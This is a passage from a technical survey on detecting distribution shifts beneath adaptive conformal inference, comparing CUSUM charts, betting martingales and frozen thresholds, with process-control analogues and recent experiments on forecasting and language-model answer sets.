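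In the paper's simulations with autocorrelated errors, the best step size depended on the delay relative to the memory of the process, which is the time over which the correlation fades to about 37% (19.5 time steps for φ = 0.95). Large step sizes gave the best interval scores when the delay was much shorter than the memory. As the delay approached the memory, the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest value tried, because a late outcome was no longer informative about the next error.

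#### Simulated shifts in the mean and the spread

The same paper simulates 800-step shifts in normally distributed errors. Either the mean moves by 0.5 to 4 standard deviations, or the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Delays range from 1 to 40 steps, and each result is an average of ten runs. The paper chooses the step size for each combination using a rule that favours a low interval score and coverage of at least 89%.

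To measure recovery, the paper takes coverage over the last 100 outcomes and counts the steps from its first fall below 89% until its return. These are some of the results with a calibration window of 250 scores:

| Shift | Delay 1 | Delay 5 | Delay 20 | Delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 1 standard deviation | 99 | 151 | 192 | 178 |
| Mean moves by 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |
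| Standard deviation grows 1.5 times | 1 | 158 | 216 | 243 |
| Standard deviation grows 8 times | 132 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

Longer delays generally made the fall in coverage deeper but didn't always make it last longer. Recovery took longer with a long delay after the milder shifts in the table, but after the largest shifts it was slightly faster with a delay of 40 than with a delay of 5. The paper's explanation for the faster recovery is that its rule set larger steps at the longest delays, which made the corrections stronger once they began.

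A burst of misses stays in a 100-step window for 100 steps, even if ACI repairs the problem at once, so values near 100 are weak evidence of how fast the repair was. The value of 1 in the third row reflects a brief dip just below 89%. The simulations also measure how quickly coverage recovers and contain no alarm, so they can't give a detection delay.

How much evidence an alarm has depends on the size of the shift. When the mean moves by 4 standard deviations, about 99% of outcomes fall outside the old interval. With a delay of 40, ACI issues 40 sets before the first miss can affect any of them, and nearly all 40 miss. A monitor can detect this at any step size. When the standard deviation grows by only 19%, as in the example with α* = 0.05, the same 40 sets contain about three excess misses, which is well within chance variation.

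Shortening the calibration window from 250 to 100 scores also sped up recovery in 24 of 28 combinations for shifts in the mean. For delays of 10, 15 and 20, the chosen step size was the same with both windows, so the gain came mainly from dropping old scores sooner. For shifts in the spread, recovery was faster with the longer window in 27 of 35 combinations. For these shifts, the selection rule had chosen much smaller steps for the short window, which probably slowed the correction.

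## Which change statistic loses the least?

With γ = 0.05, an alarm on the current level took about 1,300 steps to react when α* moved from 0.10 to 0.05, although the hits and misses from the first few hundred steps after the shift contain enough evidence to detect it. The current level loses most of this evidence because it mostly reflects the last 20 or so outcomes. Other statistics computed from the same record keep more of it.

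### Misses against the target

The usual tool for small, lasting changes is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Applied to misses, it keeps the sum

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + err_t − α − k)

and fires when S_t passes a limit. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted at every step, so that the sum keeps falling back to zero while nothing is wrong.

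A CUSUM works poorly with ACI, although it seems a natural fit. When k = 0, S_t is the fall from the highest level so far to the current one, measured in excess misses. A threshold on S_t is therefore another limit on the level, but with a worse reference point. At γ = 0.005, the highest level reaches about 0.14 within 10,000 steps without drift, and the CUSUM then hovers around nine excess misses. A complete failure of the model, starting from a level of 0.10, adds only about 21.

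A positive allowance gradually removes old peaks from the sum, along with the rise caused by the shift. After the move to α* = 0.05, the excess miss rate starts at 4.7 percentage points and shrinks as ACI adapts. With k = 0.02, the expected sum peaks at about 2.1 misses after 180 steps when γ = 0.005, then falls back towards zero. When γ = 0.05, it peaks at 0.2 misses after 18 steps.

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) shows a similar stall in an image classifier that adjusts itself while in use. On slightly brightened photographs, a test martingale rose substantially for the unadapted model but levelled off for the adapting one.

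### Misses against the adapted level

The stall comes from comparing misses with α. When nothing has changed, a set built at level α_t misses with probability α_t, so the natural quantity to add up is err_t − α_t, with α_t clipped to [0, 1]. Without a shift, this sum has no tendency to rise or fall, however much α_t varies.

It splits into two parts:

sum of (err_s − α_s) = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ + sum of (α − α_s).

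The first part is the bounded count of excess misses. The second is the accumulated gap between the target and the level, which has no bound. (The replacement at 0 and 1 changes this slightly.) Once ACI has settled after a shift, misses occur at rate α while the level stays near α*, so the sum grows by about α − α* per step.

For the standard shift, the sum grows by about 0.05 per step. On the two-piece miss-rate curve, it already grows by 0.047 at the first step after the shift, when the level is still 0.10 and 14.7% of outcomes are misses. Adaptation changes the source of this growth but hardly changes its speed. Ignoring random fluctuations, the sum after 1,000 steps is about 49 at γ = 0.005, with ten coming from excess misses, and about 50 at γ = 0.05, with one coming from excess misses.

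When the level's fluctuations are included, γ matters a little, because the miss-rate curve is steeper below α* than above it and the settled level therefore averages slightly more than α*. The table compares a limit on the level with a CUSUM of err_t − α_t that uses k = 0.02. A limit of roughly ten on this CUSUM gives an average run length of about 10,000 steps at all three step sizes. None of the works discussed here studies this statistic. The CUSUM's delays come from a normal approximation and could easily be off by a tenth or more.

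| Step size γ | Long-run growth per step | Delay, CUSUM of err_t − α_t | Delay, limit on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.046 | about 300 steps | about 280 steps |
| 0.02 | 0.042 | about 360 steps | about 370 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | about 440 steps | about 1,300 steps |

At γ = 0.005, the CUSUM does no better than the level itself, because the level already averages roughly the last 200 outcomes, which is close to the right number for detecting a shift of this size. The CUSUM does better at the large step sizes that users of the prediction sets may prefer. With it, a team using a large step size doesn't have to run a second copy of ACI with a small step size for the alarm.

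A moving average of the level gives much of the same benefit. The average of the gap α − α_s over w steps is the second part of the sum divided by w. For windows much longer than 1/γ, its standard deviation in a stable stream is about 0.3/√w whatever the step size. With a 400-step window, a fall of 0.05 is 4.4 standard deviations at γ = 0.005 and 3.4 at γ = 0.05, compared with 3.3 and 1.1 for the current level. The drawback is that a fixed window responds slowly to a sudden failure. If the model fails completely, the CUSUM of err_t − α_t passes 10 after about 11 misses, but a 400-step average takes about 170 steps to fall by 0.04.

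The sum shares two of the level's weaknesses. Its long-run growth can't exceed α, so a doubling of the errors (0.099 per step) and a tripling (0.100) look alike. Clustered misses also cause false alarms. With the correlation of φ = 0.6 from the earlier simulations, the average run length would drop from 10,000 steps to about 2,000.

### From a sum to a bet

The sum, like the level, eventually crosses a fixed limit by chance. A bet on err_t − α_t can cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it after each outcome by

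1 + λ_t(err_t − α_t),

where the stake λ_t is fixed before the outcome arrives and lies between 0 and 1/α_t. If misses really occur with probability α_t, the factor averages 1 and the wealth is a test martingale. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ.

To look for a shift of five percentage points, a monitor can choose the stake so that a miss multiplies the wealth by (α_t + 0.05)/α_t and a hit multiplies it by (0.95 − α_t)/(1 − α_t). At a level of 0.05, a miss doubles the wealth and a hit shrinks it by 5.3%. Suppose ACI issues 100 sets at that level. If α* has moved to 0.05, about ten sets miss and the wealth grows almost eightfold. If the level is low by chance, about five miss and the wealth falls to about a fifth. Gibbs and Candès checked coverage at each value of the level after the fact, and tracking the wealth turns that check into a running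 alarm.

At γ = 0.005, wealth growing at its average rate reaches 20 about 220 steps after the shift and 100 after about 330. At γ = 0.05, it takes about 320 and 490 steps. These figures assume that the wealth is 1 when the shift occurs. After a long period without a shift, it will be below 1, because the bets reduce the logarithm of the wealth on average during that period.

The CUSUM idea fixes this too. *Testing randomness* (2019) applies it to any positive martingale by raising an alarm when the current wealth reaches c times its value at some earlier step since the last alarm. The average run length is then at least c, but this guarantee slows detection. For c = 10,000, the bets above would need around 600 steps at γ = 0.005, twice the delay of a CUSUM whose limit comes from simulation.

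*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* already uses this form of bet, with the factor 1 + θ(1{u ≤ a} − a) on conformal p-values. A conformal p-value u is the share of comparison scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random, so a miss at level a means u ≤ a. Setting a to α_t gives the bet on misses. No published work seems to make that substitution or test it as an alarm on ACI. The figures here are derived from the ideal model.

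The same paper also proves that if the distribution of the p-values departs from uniform by δ at its worst point, it departs by at least δ/2 throughout some interval of values of a of length δ/4. A bettor who spreads money over many values of a will cover that interval. ACI's level depends on its past misses and may fall outside the interval, where the departure can be smaller.

### The allowance for a finite calibration set

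So far the calibration set has been unlimited. With a fixed set of n scores, the level settles slightly off target, so the sum of err_t − α_t drifts even without a shift. With 1,000 calibration scores, a one-standard-deviation sampling error in the calibration set gives a drift of 0.0095 per step, or 95 misses over 10,000 steps. The wealth is then no longer a martingale, and Ville's inequality does not apply.

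An allowance restores it. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one, the miss probability is at most a + ε at every level a simultaneously, except with probability δ', if

ε = √(ln(1/δ') / (2n)).

The monitor then bets on err_t − α_t − ε, with non-negative stakes small enough to keep the factor positive. In a stable stream of independent cases, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ + δ'. For δ' = 0.05 the allowance works out as follows:

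| Calibration scores | Allowance ε | What remains of a growth of 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 99 | 0.123 | nothing |

For the hospital with 99 past cases, the allowance exceeds the largest possible long-run growth, so only a burst of misses at the start could still set off the alarm. The inequality covers all levels at once, including levels ACI never visits, so a bound made for the lower tail would be tighter. At a single level of 0.10 with n = 1,000, the normal approximation gives an allowance of only about 0.016.

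The allowance becomes unnecessary if every new case joins the comparison set before its p-value is computed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) state in *Retrain or not retrain* that for exchangeable data the resulting p-values are independent and uniform, whatever the size of the set. A miss at level α_t then has probability exactly α_t. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments* that a bettor who sees the full data has no useful fair bet against exchangeability, because any such martingale stays constant, so the stakes may depend only on past p-values. ACI's level meets this condition because it changes only with past misses, but a stake that reacts to patients' records would not.

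Keeping the monitor exact dilutes its original cases with new ones. If the hospital adds each patient to its 99 cases, half the pool is new after 99 more patients, and the sum grows half as fast. A ward that scores 200 patients a day reaches that point in about half a day.

### What a single bit leaves out

Every statistic so far uses one bit per case, hit or miss. To measure how much evidence this discards, we can compare the average gain in log wealth per step for bettors who know the distributions before and after the shift. Suppose normally distributed errors grow by 19%, the shift that moves α* to 0.05. A bettor who sees the full error gains 0.035 per step. One who sees only hits and misses gains 0.021, at either the original cut-off or the settled level of 0.05. The bit therefore keeps about 60% of the evidence.

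That figure holds only for shifts that affect the bit. Suppose the model's errors double for easy patients but stay within the old cut-off, and its largest errors don't change. The miss rate and the level then stay the same, so no statistic computed from the level's path can detect the shift at any step size, although the scores would show it clearly.

#### A frozen threshold

The smallest change from monitoring the path is to keep the original threshold for monitoring while ACI adapts a separate one for the prediction sets. Each outcome is also compared with the frozen threshold, and an ordinary CUSUM tracks those misses relative to α. α is the right reference here because nothing corrects the frozen threshold.

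The frozen count detects the small shift modestly faster. With normal errors and the same false-alarm rate, its delay is about 190 steps, compared with about 230 for misses against the adapted level at γ = 0.005. On the two-piece curve there is almost no difference. The frozen count has a bigger advantage in severe shifts. When errors double, 41% of outcomes fall outside the frozen threshold, and when they triple, 58% do, while the adapted level is near zero in both cases. The frozen count also doesn't depend on γ, on delays in ACI's updates or on saturation.

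It needs a correct starting cut-off, so the allowance for a finite calibration set applies to it as well. It also assumes that a given score means the same thing over time. If the team refits the model every night, the old cut-off doesn't apply to the new model's scores, and the team has to either keep the old model running alongside the new one or restart the monitor.

#### Scanning for the start of a change

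*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* builds a frozen threshold into the prediction method itself. Its algorithm, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 and more steps, and holds the score threshold q constant within each round. The detection statistic is the block coverage error, which counts hits at q from step s to step t and subtracts the expected number:

sum from s to t of (1{score ≤ q} − (1 − α)).

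DriftOCP divides the absolute value of a block's sum by the square root of the block's length, because chance alone produces a sum about that large. After every outcome, it checks the blocks from every starting point s in the current round and declares a drift if any of them exceeds the limit. It then starts a new stage of short rounds. If it finds no drift during the round, it uses that round's scores to set the threshold for the next one.

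Trying all starting points guards against cancellation. If coverage at q is too high for a while and then too low, the total since the start of the round can return to zero, but the total over just the low period is still large in absolute value. Because the scan uses absolute values, it also detects improvements, which a hospital might want to know about but should not confuse with harm.

The paper proves that DriftOCP's accumulated coverage errors are as small as any method can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns coverage, and the limit it uses, 24√(log(4τ)) for a round that starts at step τ, is far too high for a practical alarm. In the ninth round, which starts at step 9,841 if no drift has been declared, a model that missed every outcome would need about 7,500 steps to exceed it. The statistic is sound, but using it as an alarm requires finding a lower limit by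 simulation.

#### Betting on the whole p-value

Conformal test martingales use the p-value itself, not just whether it lies below α_t. A common betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides its capital among a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and moves a little capital between them at each step. Vovk and colleagues tried it on the red and white wines on which ACI produced so few infinite intervals. They trained models to predict quality scores for white wines, calibrated them on about 1,100 other whites, and then switched to 1,599 reds. With a random forest, all three of their martingales reached values around 10^70. With a neural network, CUSUM, which takes the maximum growth since any earlier step, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up the growth since every earlier step, would both have fired within 100 red wines even at a limit of 10^9.

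How fast the wealth grew depended heavily on the score. It grew fastest with the signed error and more slowly with the absolute error, the kind of score the hospital uses. In one run with absolute errors, the wealth stopped growing after about 900 red wines, because by then the comparison set contained enough red wines that new ones were no longer unusual.

The Simple Jumper's bets are linear, so they detect only a change in the average p-value. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the linear bets with polynomial ones to detect changes in the spread or skewness of the p-values. Betting on misses is also limited, because it responds only to the share of p-values below α_t.

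*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) raises two objections to using conformal martingales as alarms. The martingales don't in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and they can't detect a shift that was present from the first case, because the shifted cases are exchangeable with one another. Detection improved when the shift came early in deployment instead, but the martingales still missed it in a large fraction of 50 simulated runs. Starting the sequence with calibration data from before deployment, as in the wine experiment, provides earlier cases for comparison. A bet on misses with non-negative stakes partly avoids the first objection, because it gains only when more outcomes than expected fall outside their prediction sets.

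Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2025), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, study CUSUM run on such a martingale. Unlike the classical procedure, which assumes a known distribution before the change, the conformal one tests only whether the data are independent draws from some fixed distribution. They prove a new limit on false alarms and the first result on how soon the alarm comes. The second result requires a description of the change, which they call a "soft model" because a wrong description delays the alarm but does not affect the limit on false alarms. This suits a hospital, which can guess what a shift might look like but shouldn't have to let its false-alarm rate depend on the guess.

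All these guarantees require exchangeability before the change. On a stream with autocorrelated errors, a conformal martingale can grow without any drift because it correctly detects that the data are not exchangeable. A CUSUM at a frozen threshold, with its alarm limit set by replaying long stretches of past data, is probably safer there.

### The same problem in factories

Process engineers met this problem decades before ACI. A controller adjusts a valve or a temperature to keep a product on target, and the adjustment hides the fault that made it necessary. In *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, Kramer and Box (1992) discuss regulation, which keeps the output on target, separately from monitoring, which looks for causes that somebody could remove. The engineer John MacGregor had described automatic control strategies as "bandaids that hide things that should be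 improved".

*A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* (Tsung, 2001) analyses integral control, the rule that ACI applies to misses. After a lasting shift, integral control brings the average output error back to zero, so a chart of the output can reveal the shift only during a short "window of opportunity". Because the correction stays displaced, Tsung sees promise in charting it directly.

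His simulations show that this doesn't always help. He shifted the mean of four kinds of autocorrelated disturbance by two standard deviations, under a controller designed to minimise the squared error. Each chart had an average run length of about 370 observations without a shift. The table gives the average number of observations until the alarm, where φ and θ are the autoregressive and moving-average coefficients of the disturbance.

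| φ | θ | Chart of the correction | Chart of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

In the second row, the output chart is faster on average, but in the run that Tsung plots, it missed its window for detection and gave no alarm for 50 observations, while the correction chart signaled at the 16th. Which chart is better depends on the disturbance, which nobody knows exactly, so Tsung recommends monitoring both. Two separate charts raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a wider limit. A single statistic can instead combine the two and account for their correlation, but it needs a good estimate of that correlation.

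He advises against charting the correction's one-step forecast errors, because under his controller they are just the output in different units. These errors are more useful in ACI. In a stable stream the expected next level is α_t + γ(α − α_t), so the forecast error is −γ(err_t − α_t), a rescaled miss against the adapted level. A single error provides almost no information, but the sum of the errors keeps growing after a shift. This agrees with Scott Vander Wiel's finding, which Tsung reports, that CUSUM charts are better than charts of single observations for monitoring forecast errors.

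Other engineers monitored only the output and looked for the pattern that feedback leaves in it. Nembhard (2006), in *Cuscore Statistics to Monitor a Non-stationary System*, designed cumulative score (Cuscore) charts for spikes, steps, bumps and ramps in controlled processes. Nembhard and Chen (2006), in *Cuscore control charts for generalized feedback-control systems*, found that detection was poor for certain fault patterns and added a second test for them.

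A chart that compares ACI's misses with α can gather only limited evidence of a shift, however it weights the outcomes. After the standard shift, the excess miss rate decays exponentially, so the total evidence is finite. By a normal approximation, that evidence multiplies the odds of a shift by less than 4 at γ = 0.005 and by about 1.1 at γ = 0.05. If the chart instead compares misses with the adapted level, the mean difference settles at a value above zero. *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts* (Han and Tsung, 2005) proves that for changes that approach a steady value, a likelihood-ratio test that estimates the change from the data outperforms both Cuscore and CUSUM in nearly all cases, provided false alarms are rare. This result favours scanning many possible start times and sizes when the size of the shift is unknown.

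Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, studied a General Electric polymer plant where a controller set the amount of catalyst in each batch to hold the viscosity on target. They observe that when the control rule is known, the output and the corrections contain exactly the same information. This is also true of ACI, since anyone who knows the starting level can reconstruct the path from the misses, or the misses from the path. The choice of which series to plot therefore matters less than whether the statistic takes the feedback into account.

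The controller was deliberately designed without integral action, so about a quarter of any lasting shift remained in the viscosity, where an ordinary CUSUM could detect it. An ACI user could imitate this by pulling the level back towards α at every step, but some excess misses would then be permanent and the coverage guarantee would be lost. A frozen threshold leaves a similar signal of the shift without harming the prediction sets.

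After the plant introduced the controller and the chart, the standard deviation of the viscosity fell by 35%. Engineers traced some of the alarms to a faulty feed valve that left catalyst in the line, and most of the others coincided with identifiable thermal events. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control and began rebuilding its heat-exchange system.

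## What have experiments with alarms beside adapting systems found?

Three studies from 2026 ran alarms beside self-correcting systems, but none of the alarms monitored α_t. The first study applied online conformal prediction, which is close to ACI, to a language model's answers. The other two used forecasting models whose corrections change the forecast itself, so their results apply to α_t only by analogy.

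### Answer sets that kept their size

The earlier example of a shift towards philosophy questions comes from *Certified Adaptive Refresh*. Dubey and Huo ran an adapting threshold and a frozen one on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They scored each answer option by how low a probability a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, assigned to its text. The frozen threshold came from 80 calibration questions. Each run began with 500 ordinary questions and then drew the next 4,500 from a single subject.

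| Questions after the first 500 | Adapting: misses | Adapting: options per set | Frozen: misses | Frozen: options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10.1% | 8.84 | 12.6% | 8.63 |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 8.54 | 23.6% | 7.71 |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 8.89 | 48.6% | 5.65 |

The sets barely grew, even though a large rise in the threshold would normally enlarge them, because the scores contained almost no information about which option was right. If they contained none, a set would need nine of the ten options to cover 90% of answers on any subject. The adapting sets came close to that, with 8.84 options covering 89.9% of answers without a shift and 8.89 covering 89.3% on philosophy. Right and wrong options both tended to score higher on philosophy questions, so the old threshold excluded many of both and the raised threshold let them back in.

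Set size might be a better signal with a stronger model, or with intervals that have no maximum width. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) plots ACI intervals around a release of the coding agent Windsurf. The intervals widened by 35% within six hours and then settled over 48 hours, so even there the signal was temporary.

Dubey and Huo don't report the adapting threshold's path or step size for this comparison, but the miss rates give a rough estimate of its net movement. Over 4,500 questions, a miss rate of 10.7% is about 32 misses above the target, compared with about 5 above it without a shift. If the step was fixed, the threshold ended roughly 32 steps higher than it started. Whether that rise would stand out from chance movement depends on the step size.

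Their own alarm used only the frozen threshold's misses. It bets that the miss rate exceeds an allowance, an upper bound on the frozen miss rate that an audit established beforehand, and fires when its wealth from these bets reaches 40. The experiment used 14 subjects and five splits of the data, with six runs for each combination of subject and split. A separate audit classified a combination as harmful if its miss rate was clearly above the allowance. The alarm fired in all 210 harmful runs, and in 86% of them it fired by question 1,500. It did not fire in any of the 222 benign or unshifted runs or the 18 borderline runs.

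That separation is impressive, but the setup limits what it shows. The allowances ranged from 7.5% to 19.9%, so on the loosest split a rise in misses from 10% to 19% would count as benign. Each subject also had only 30 questions per split, so a run repeated each question about 150 times. A follow-up on 150 unused philosophy questions supported the main result. The alarm fired in all 30 shifted runs, with a median delay of 149 questions, and in none of the 30 unshifted runs.

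If the scores are normal and the shift to philosophy raises them all by the same amount, the frozen miss rates imply a rise of 1.1 standard deviations and an ideal level of about 0.008 for α_t. With γ = 0.005, α_t would on average fall to 0.060 in about 30 steps. This is much faster than the monitor's 149 steps, but the comparison is unfair because the monitor keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5% for the whole deployment. An alarm limit of 0.060 gives a false alarm every 10,000 steps or so even with unlimited calibration data, and far more often with 80 scores. With only 80 scores, α_t would also saturate soon after reaching the limit.

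#### A looser threshold silences the alarm

In another experiment, they replaced a 0.5-billion-parameter model with the 1.5-billion one partway through a stream in which the mix of subjects was drifting, and carried over the alarm's wealth. When the new threshold came from the new model's scores, misses stayed at 21%, above the allowance of 17.5%, and the alarm fired in 92.5% of 200 runs. When the threshold came from the old model's scores, it was too loose for the new model, so misses fell to 14.0% and the alarm never fired.

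The subject mix had drifted in both cases. This experiment loosened its threshold by mistake, while ACI does so by design, but the effect on this kind of alarm is the same.

### Alarms on streams where nobody had injected a change

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal test martingale to control a system that corrects forecasts as it runs. Three frozen forecasting models each predicted the next 96 values of a series, and an adapter then adjusted the forecasts with a Kalman filter, which revises running estimates as observations arrive. The adapter's updates and the martingale both used the adapter's standardised errors, and the martingale fired when its wealth reached 20. On exchangeable data, a textbook martingale would reach 20 in at most 5% of runs.

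The streams covered transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the system on the same streams and examined its components to find out why it fired. The two papers share two authors, so the second explains the first paper's results but doesn't independently confirm them.

| Errors that the martingale read | Runs with an alarm |
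|---|---|
| Independent random scores, no adapter | at most 1 of 60 |
| Synthetic data without drift, full system | 60 of 60 |
| The same, with the adapter's noise estimate held fixed | 1 to 3 of 60 |
| Real streams, three versions of the system | 135 of 135 |
| Real streams, noise estimate held fixed | 45 of 45 |
| Real streams, frozen forecasts without an adapter | 45 of 45 |

The first row rules out a programming error as the main explanation. In the synthetic runs, the alarms occurred because the adapter's noise estimate was still converging when monitoring began. As the estimate shrank, the standardised errors grew from an average of about 90 to 96, and the martingale correctly detected the trend. Waiting 2,000 steps before monitoring removed every alarm.

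That remedy for the noise estimate made no difference on the real streams. Successive 96-step forecasts there start one step apart, so their outcomes share 95 of 96 values and one odd value affects 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect with simulated errors whose true distribution the scorer knew. Only 2 or 3 of 60 runs crossed the limit when each forecast had fresh noise, compared with 58 or 59 when forecasts shared their noise as real ones do. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simulation and greatly reduced crossings on the real streams.

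Overlap doesn't fully explain the alarms, since forecast errors at a single horizon also crossed the alarm threshold in many runs. In these papers, "clean" means only that nobody had tampered with the data. Weather and traffic change with the seasons, so some of the 135 runs may have raised alarms at real changes. The result shows that the martingale's guarantee didn't apply to these streams, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate.

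More elaborate monitors did no better. Han and colleagues replayed WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues that runs a second martingale on the inputs and reweights its calibration data when that martingale detects a shift. WATCH crossed its limit in all 180 runs, at a median of 25 steps, and in 141 of them it did so before any reweighting could start. Han and colleagues chose the input features for the replay, so another set-up might behave differently.

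#### The same problems on the scale of α_t

Overlapping outcomes would also disturb an alarm on α_t, even though ACI keeps its coverage under them. For overlapping 96-step outcomes at γ = 0.005, the earlier approximation gives a variance about 50 times larger than without overlap. The standard deviation of α_t would then be 0.11, which is more than the distance from α to zero, so no limit below α could serve as a useful alarm.

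Updating ACI only on every 96th outcome would restore the independence, but the delay of about 280 updates for the small lasting shift would then last about 27,000 time steps, twice the length of the shortest test stream in these experiments.

The converging noise estimate would also produce a false sign of drift in ACI. If a user took the calibration scores from the first tenth of a synthetic run, when they averaged 90, and kept using them after the average had reached 96, the ideal level would be about 0.04, assuming the scores follow a chi-square distribution that changes only in scale. α_t would fall as it does after a real shift, although nothing in the data had changed.

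### The adapter hides a lasting shift from its own alarm

To test for masking, Han and colleagues shifted the outcomes by a constant amount, about one standard deviation, from 60% of the way through each test stream until the end. In every stream except the weather one, the adapter's scores rose to 1.6–5.5 times their usual size over the next 96 steps, then fell back to around or below their old level. The frozen forecasts' scores stayed at 14–17 times their usual size for the 2,000 steps the paper examines.

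They then ran an e-detector on every 96th score in both sets. An e-detector accumulates betting evidence and raises an alarm when that evidence passes a limit A. If its assumptions hold, it runs for an average of at least A scores before a false alarm.

| Scores from | Limit A | Alarms within 960 steps of the shift | Alarms in unshifted copies over the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 20 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
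| Adapter | 400 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Frozen forecasts | 20 | 39 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Frozen forecasts | 400 | 28 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the adapter, because a detector that uses one score in 96 receives at most one of the enlarged scores. But a martingale that used every score did no better. It crossed its limit after the shift in 20% to 22% of runs, and just as often in the unshifted copies.

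The 45 runs also come from only five streams, each tested with three forecasting models and three random seeds per model. Within 480 steps, the frozen detector with a limit of 400 had fired in all nine runs on each of three streams and in none on electricity or weather. Since runs on the same stream all had the same outcome, the result is closer to three successes out of five than to 27 out of 45.

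This does not count directly against an alarm on α_t. The adapter's errors correspond to ACI's misses, while α_t corresponds to the slope and intercept the adapter uses to correct each forecast.

The slope and intercept changed to correct for the shift, and Han and colleagues put no alarm on them. Their experiment therefore shows that a corrected system's errors can hide a shift, but not how well the correction itself would reveal one.

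### When the alarm changes the learner

In both forecasting papers, an alarm also triggered a response that made the adapter learn faster. On the weather stream, a disturbance around step 18,500 made the martingale fire every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the response switched on. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was then 12 times that of the same adapter without an alarm. With the other two, all six runs diverged. Han and Qu traced the divergence to one part of the response, which inflated the adapter's uncertainty about its own estimates. The divergence didn't occur on clean weather data when outcomes arrived 96 steps late.

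Gentler responses also had drawbacks. Han and colleagues paused the adapter for 480 steps after each alarm from the frozen forecasts. After a real shift with immediate feedback, pausing raised the error to 1.42 times that of the uninterrupted adapter, and switching to the frozen forecast raised it to 6.66 times. When the apparent shift was a block of corrupted outcomes, switching cut the error by a third. The alarm couldn't distinguish a real shift from corrupted outcomes, so neither response was right for both.

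An alarm on α_t creates such a loop if it resets the level to 0.10, but not if it only notifies somebody. Suppose the alarm limit is 0.060, γ is 0.005 and the ideal level has moved to 0.05. Each reset undoes the correction from eight excess misses, and the level needs about 280 steps to reach the limit again. The miss rate would stay near 12.9% for as long as the shift lasted, and the coverage guarantee would no longer hold.

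A reset makes more sense if it also replaces the calibration data, as DriftOCP does in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*.

Han and Qu recommend publishing the raw number of alarms on clean data next to any claimed guarantee. They also want developers to run the deployed code for as long as the real deployment, on data known to satisfy its assumptions, and to check the scores for dependence. A standard test for autocorrelation can miss dependence, however. On the weather stream, it found nothing because one extreme error dominated the calculation.

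### The missing comparison

Two separate groups have found that an adapting system's errors can look normal while a frozen reference shows a lasting shift. The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from one group and concerns martingales, but dependence between outcomes would also affect α_t. Nobody has measured whether α_t detects a shift sooner or later than a frozen threshold when both have the same false alarm rate.

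The experiment would take little compute. Each run would use one model, one calibration set and one stream of scores to compute three things: α_t, the sum of misses against α_t, and the misses at the frozen threshold. No alarm should trigger a response, so that all three are computed from the same data. Useful settings would include step sizes of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 and calibration sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 scores, with a fresh calibration set for every run.

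Each alarm needs its own limit, set on simulated streams without a shift. Leong did this for a monitor of safety classifiers, placing the limit at the 97th percentile of the largest values from 50 such streams. On 200 no-shift streams per classifier, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, which suggests that 50 streams are too few to set the limit reliably. With 2,000 runs, a false alarm rate of 5% can be estimated to within about one percentage point.

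The simulated streams also have to resemble the real ones. In Leong's experiment, false alarms rose 5.4-fold under more varied traffic until the limits were recalibrated on that traffic. The length of the stream matters too. When Dubey and Huo set CUSUM limits for 5% false alarms over 5,000 steps and ran them for 20,000, the rate rose to between 19% and 27%.

All the alarms should have the same reference data. Leong found that a betting test seemed to beat a simpler detector on faint shifts only because it had more reference scores. For the frozen threshold, *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a way to use a small calibration set without a large safety allowance. It derives the exact probability of each new score's rank among the calibration scores, given the earlier ranks. For the hospital's cut-off, the 90th of 99 scores, the probability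 of a miss works out as

(10 + misses so far) / (100 + cases so far).

A bet against this probability is fair despite the small calibration set, but the probability slowly adjusts to a shift. If the miss rate doubles to 20% after 900 normal cases, the probability rises from 10% to 15% over the next 1,000.

The shifts should include a small lasting one, a severe one, a slow drift and a brief disturbance, each paired with an unshifted copy of the same stream. Using autocorrelated scores would test whether the ranking from the ideal chain, in which α_t performs much worse than the alternatives only at large step sizes, holds in practice.

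The most informative condition may be a model that the team refits every night, because a frozen threshold is awkward to maintain there and α_t is already computed for the prediction sets. If α_t can't detect a useful share of shifts in that condition at a false alarm rate that staff would tolerate, it offers little that a frozen threshold doesn't.

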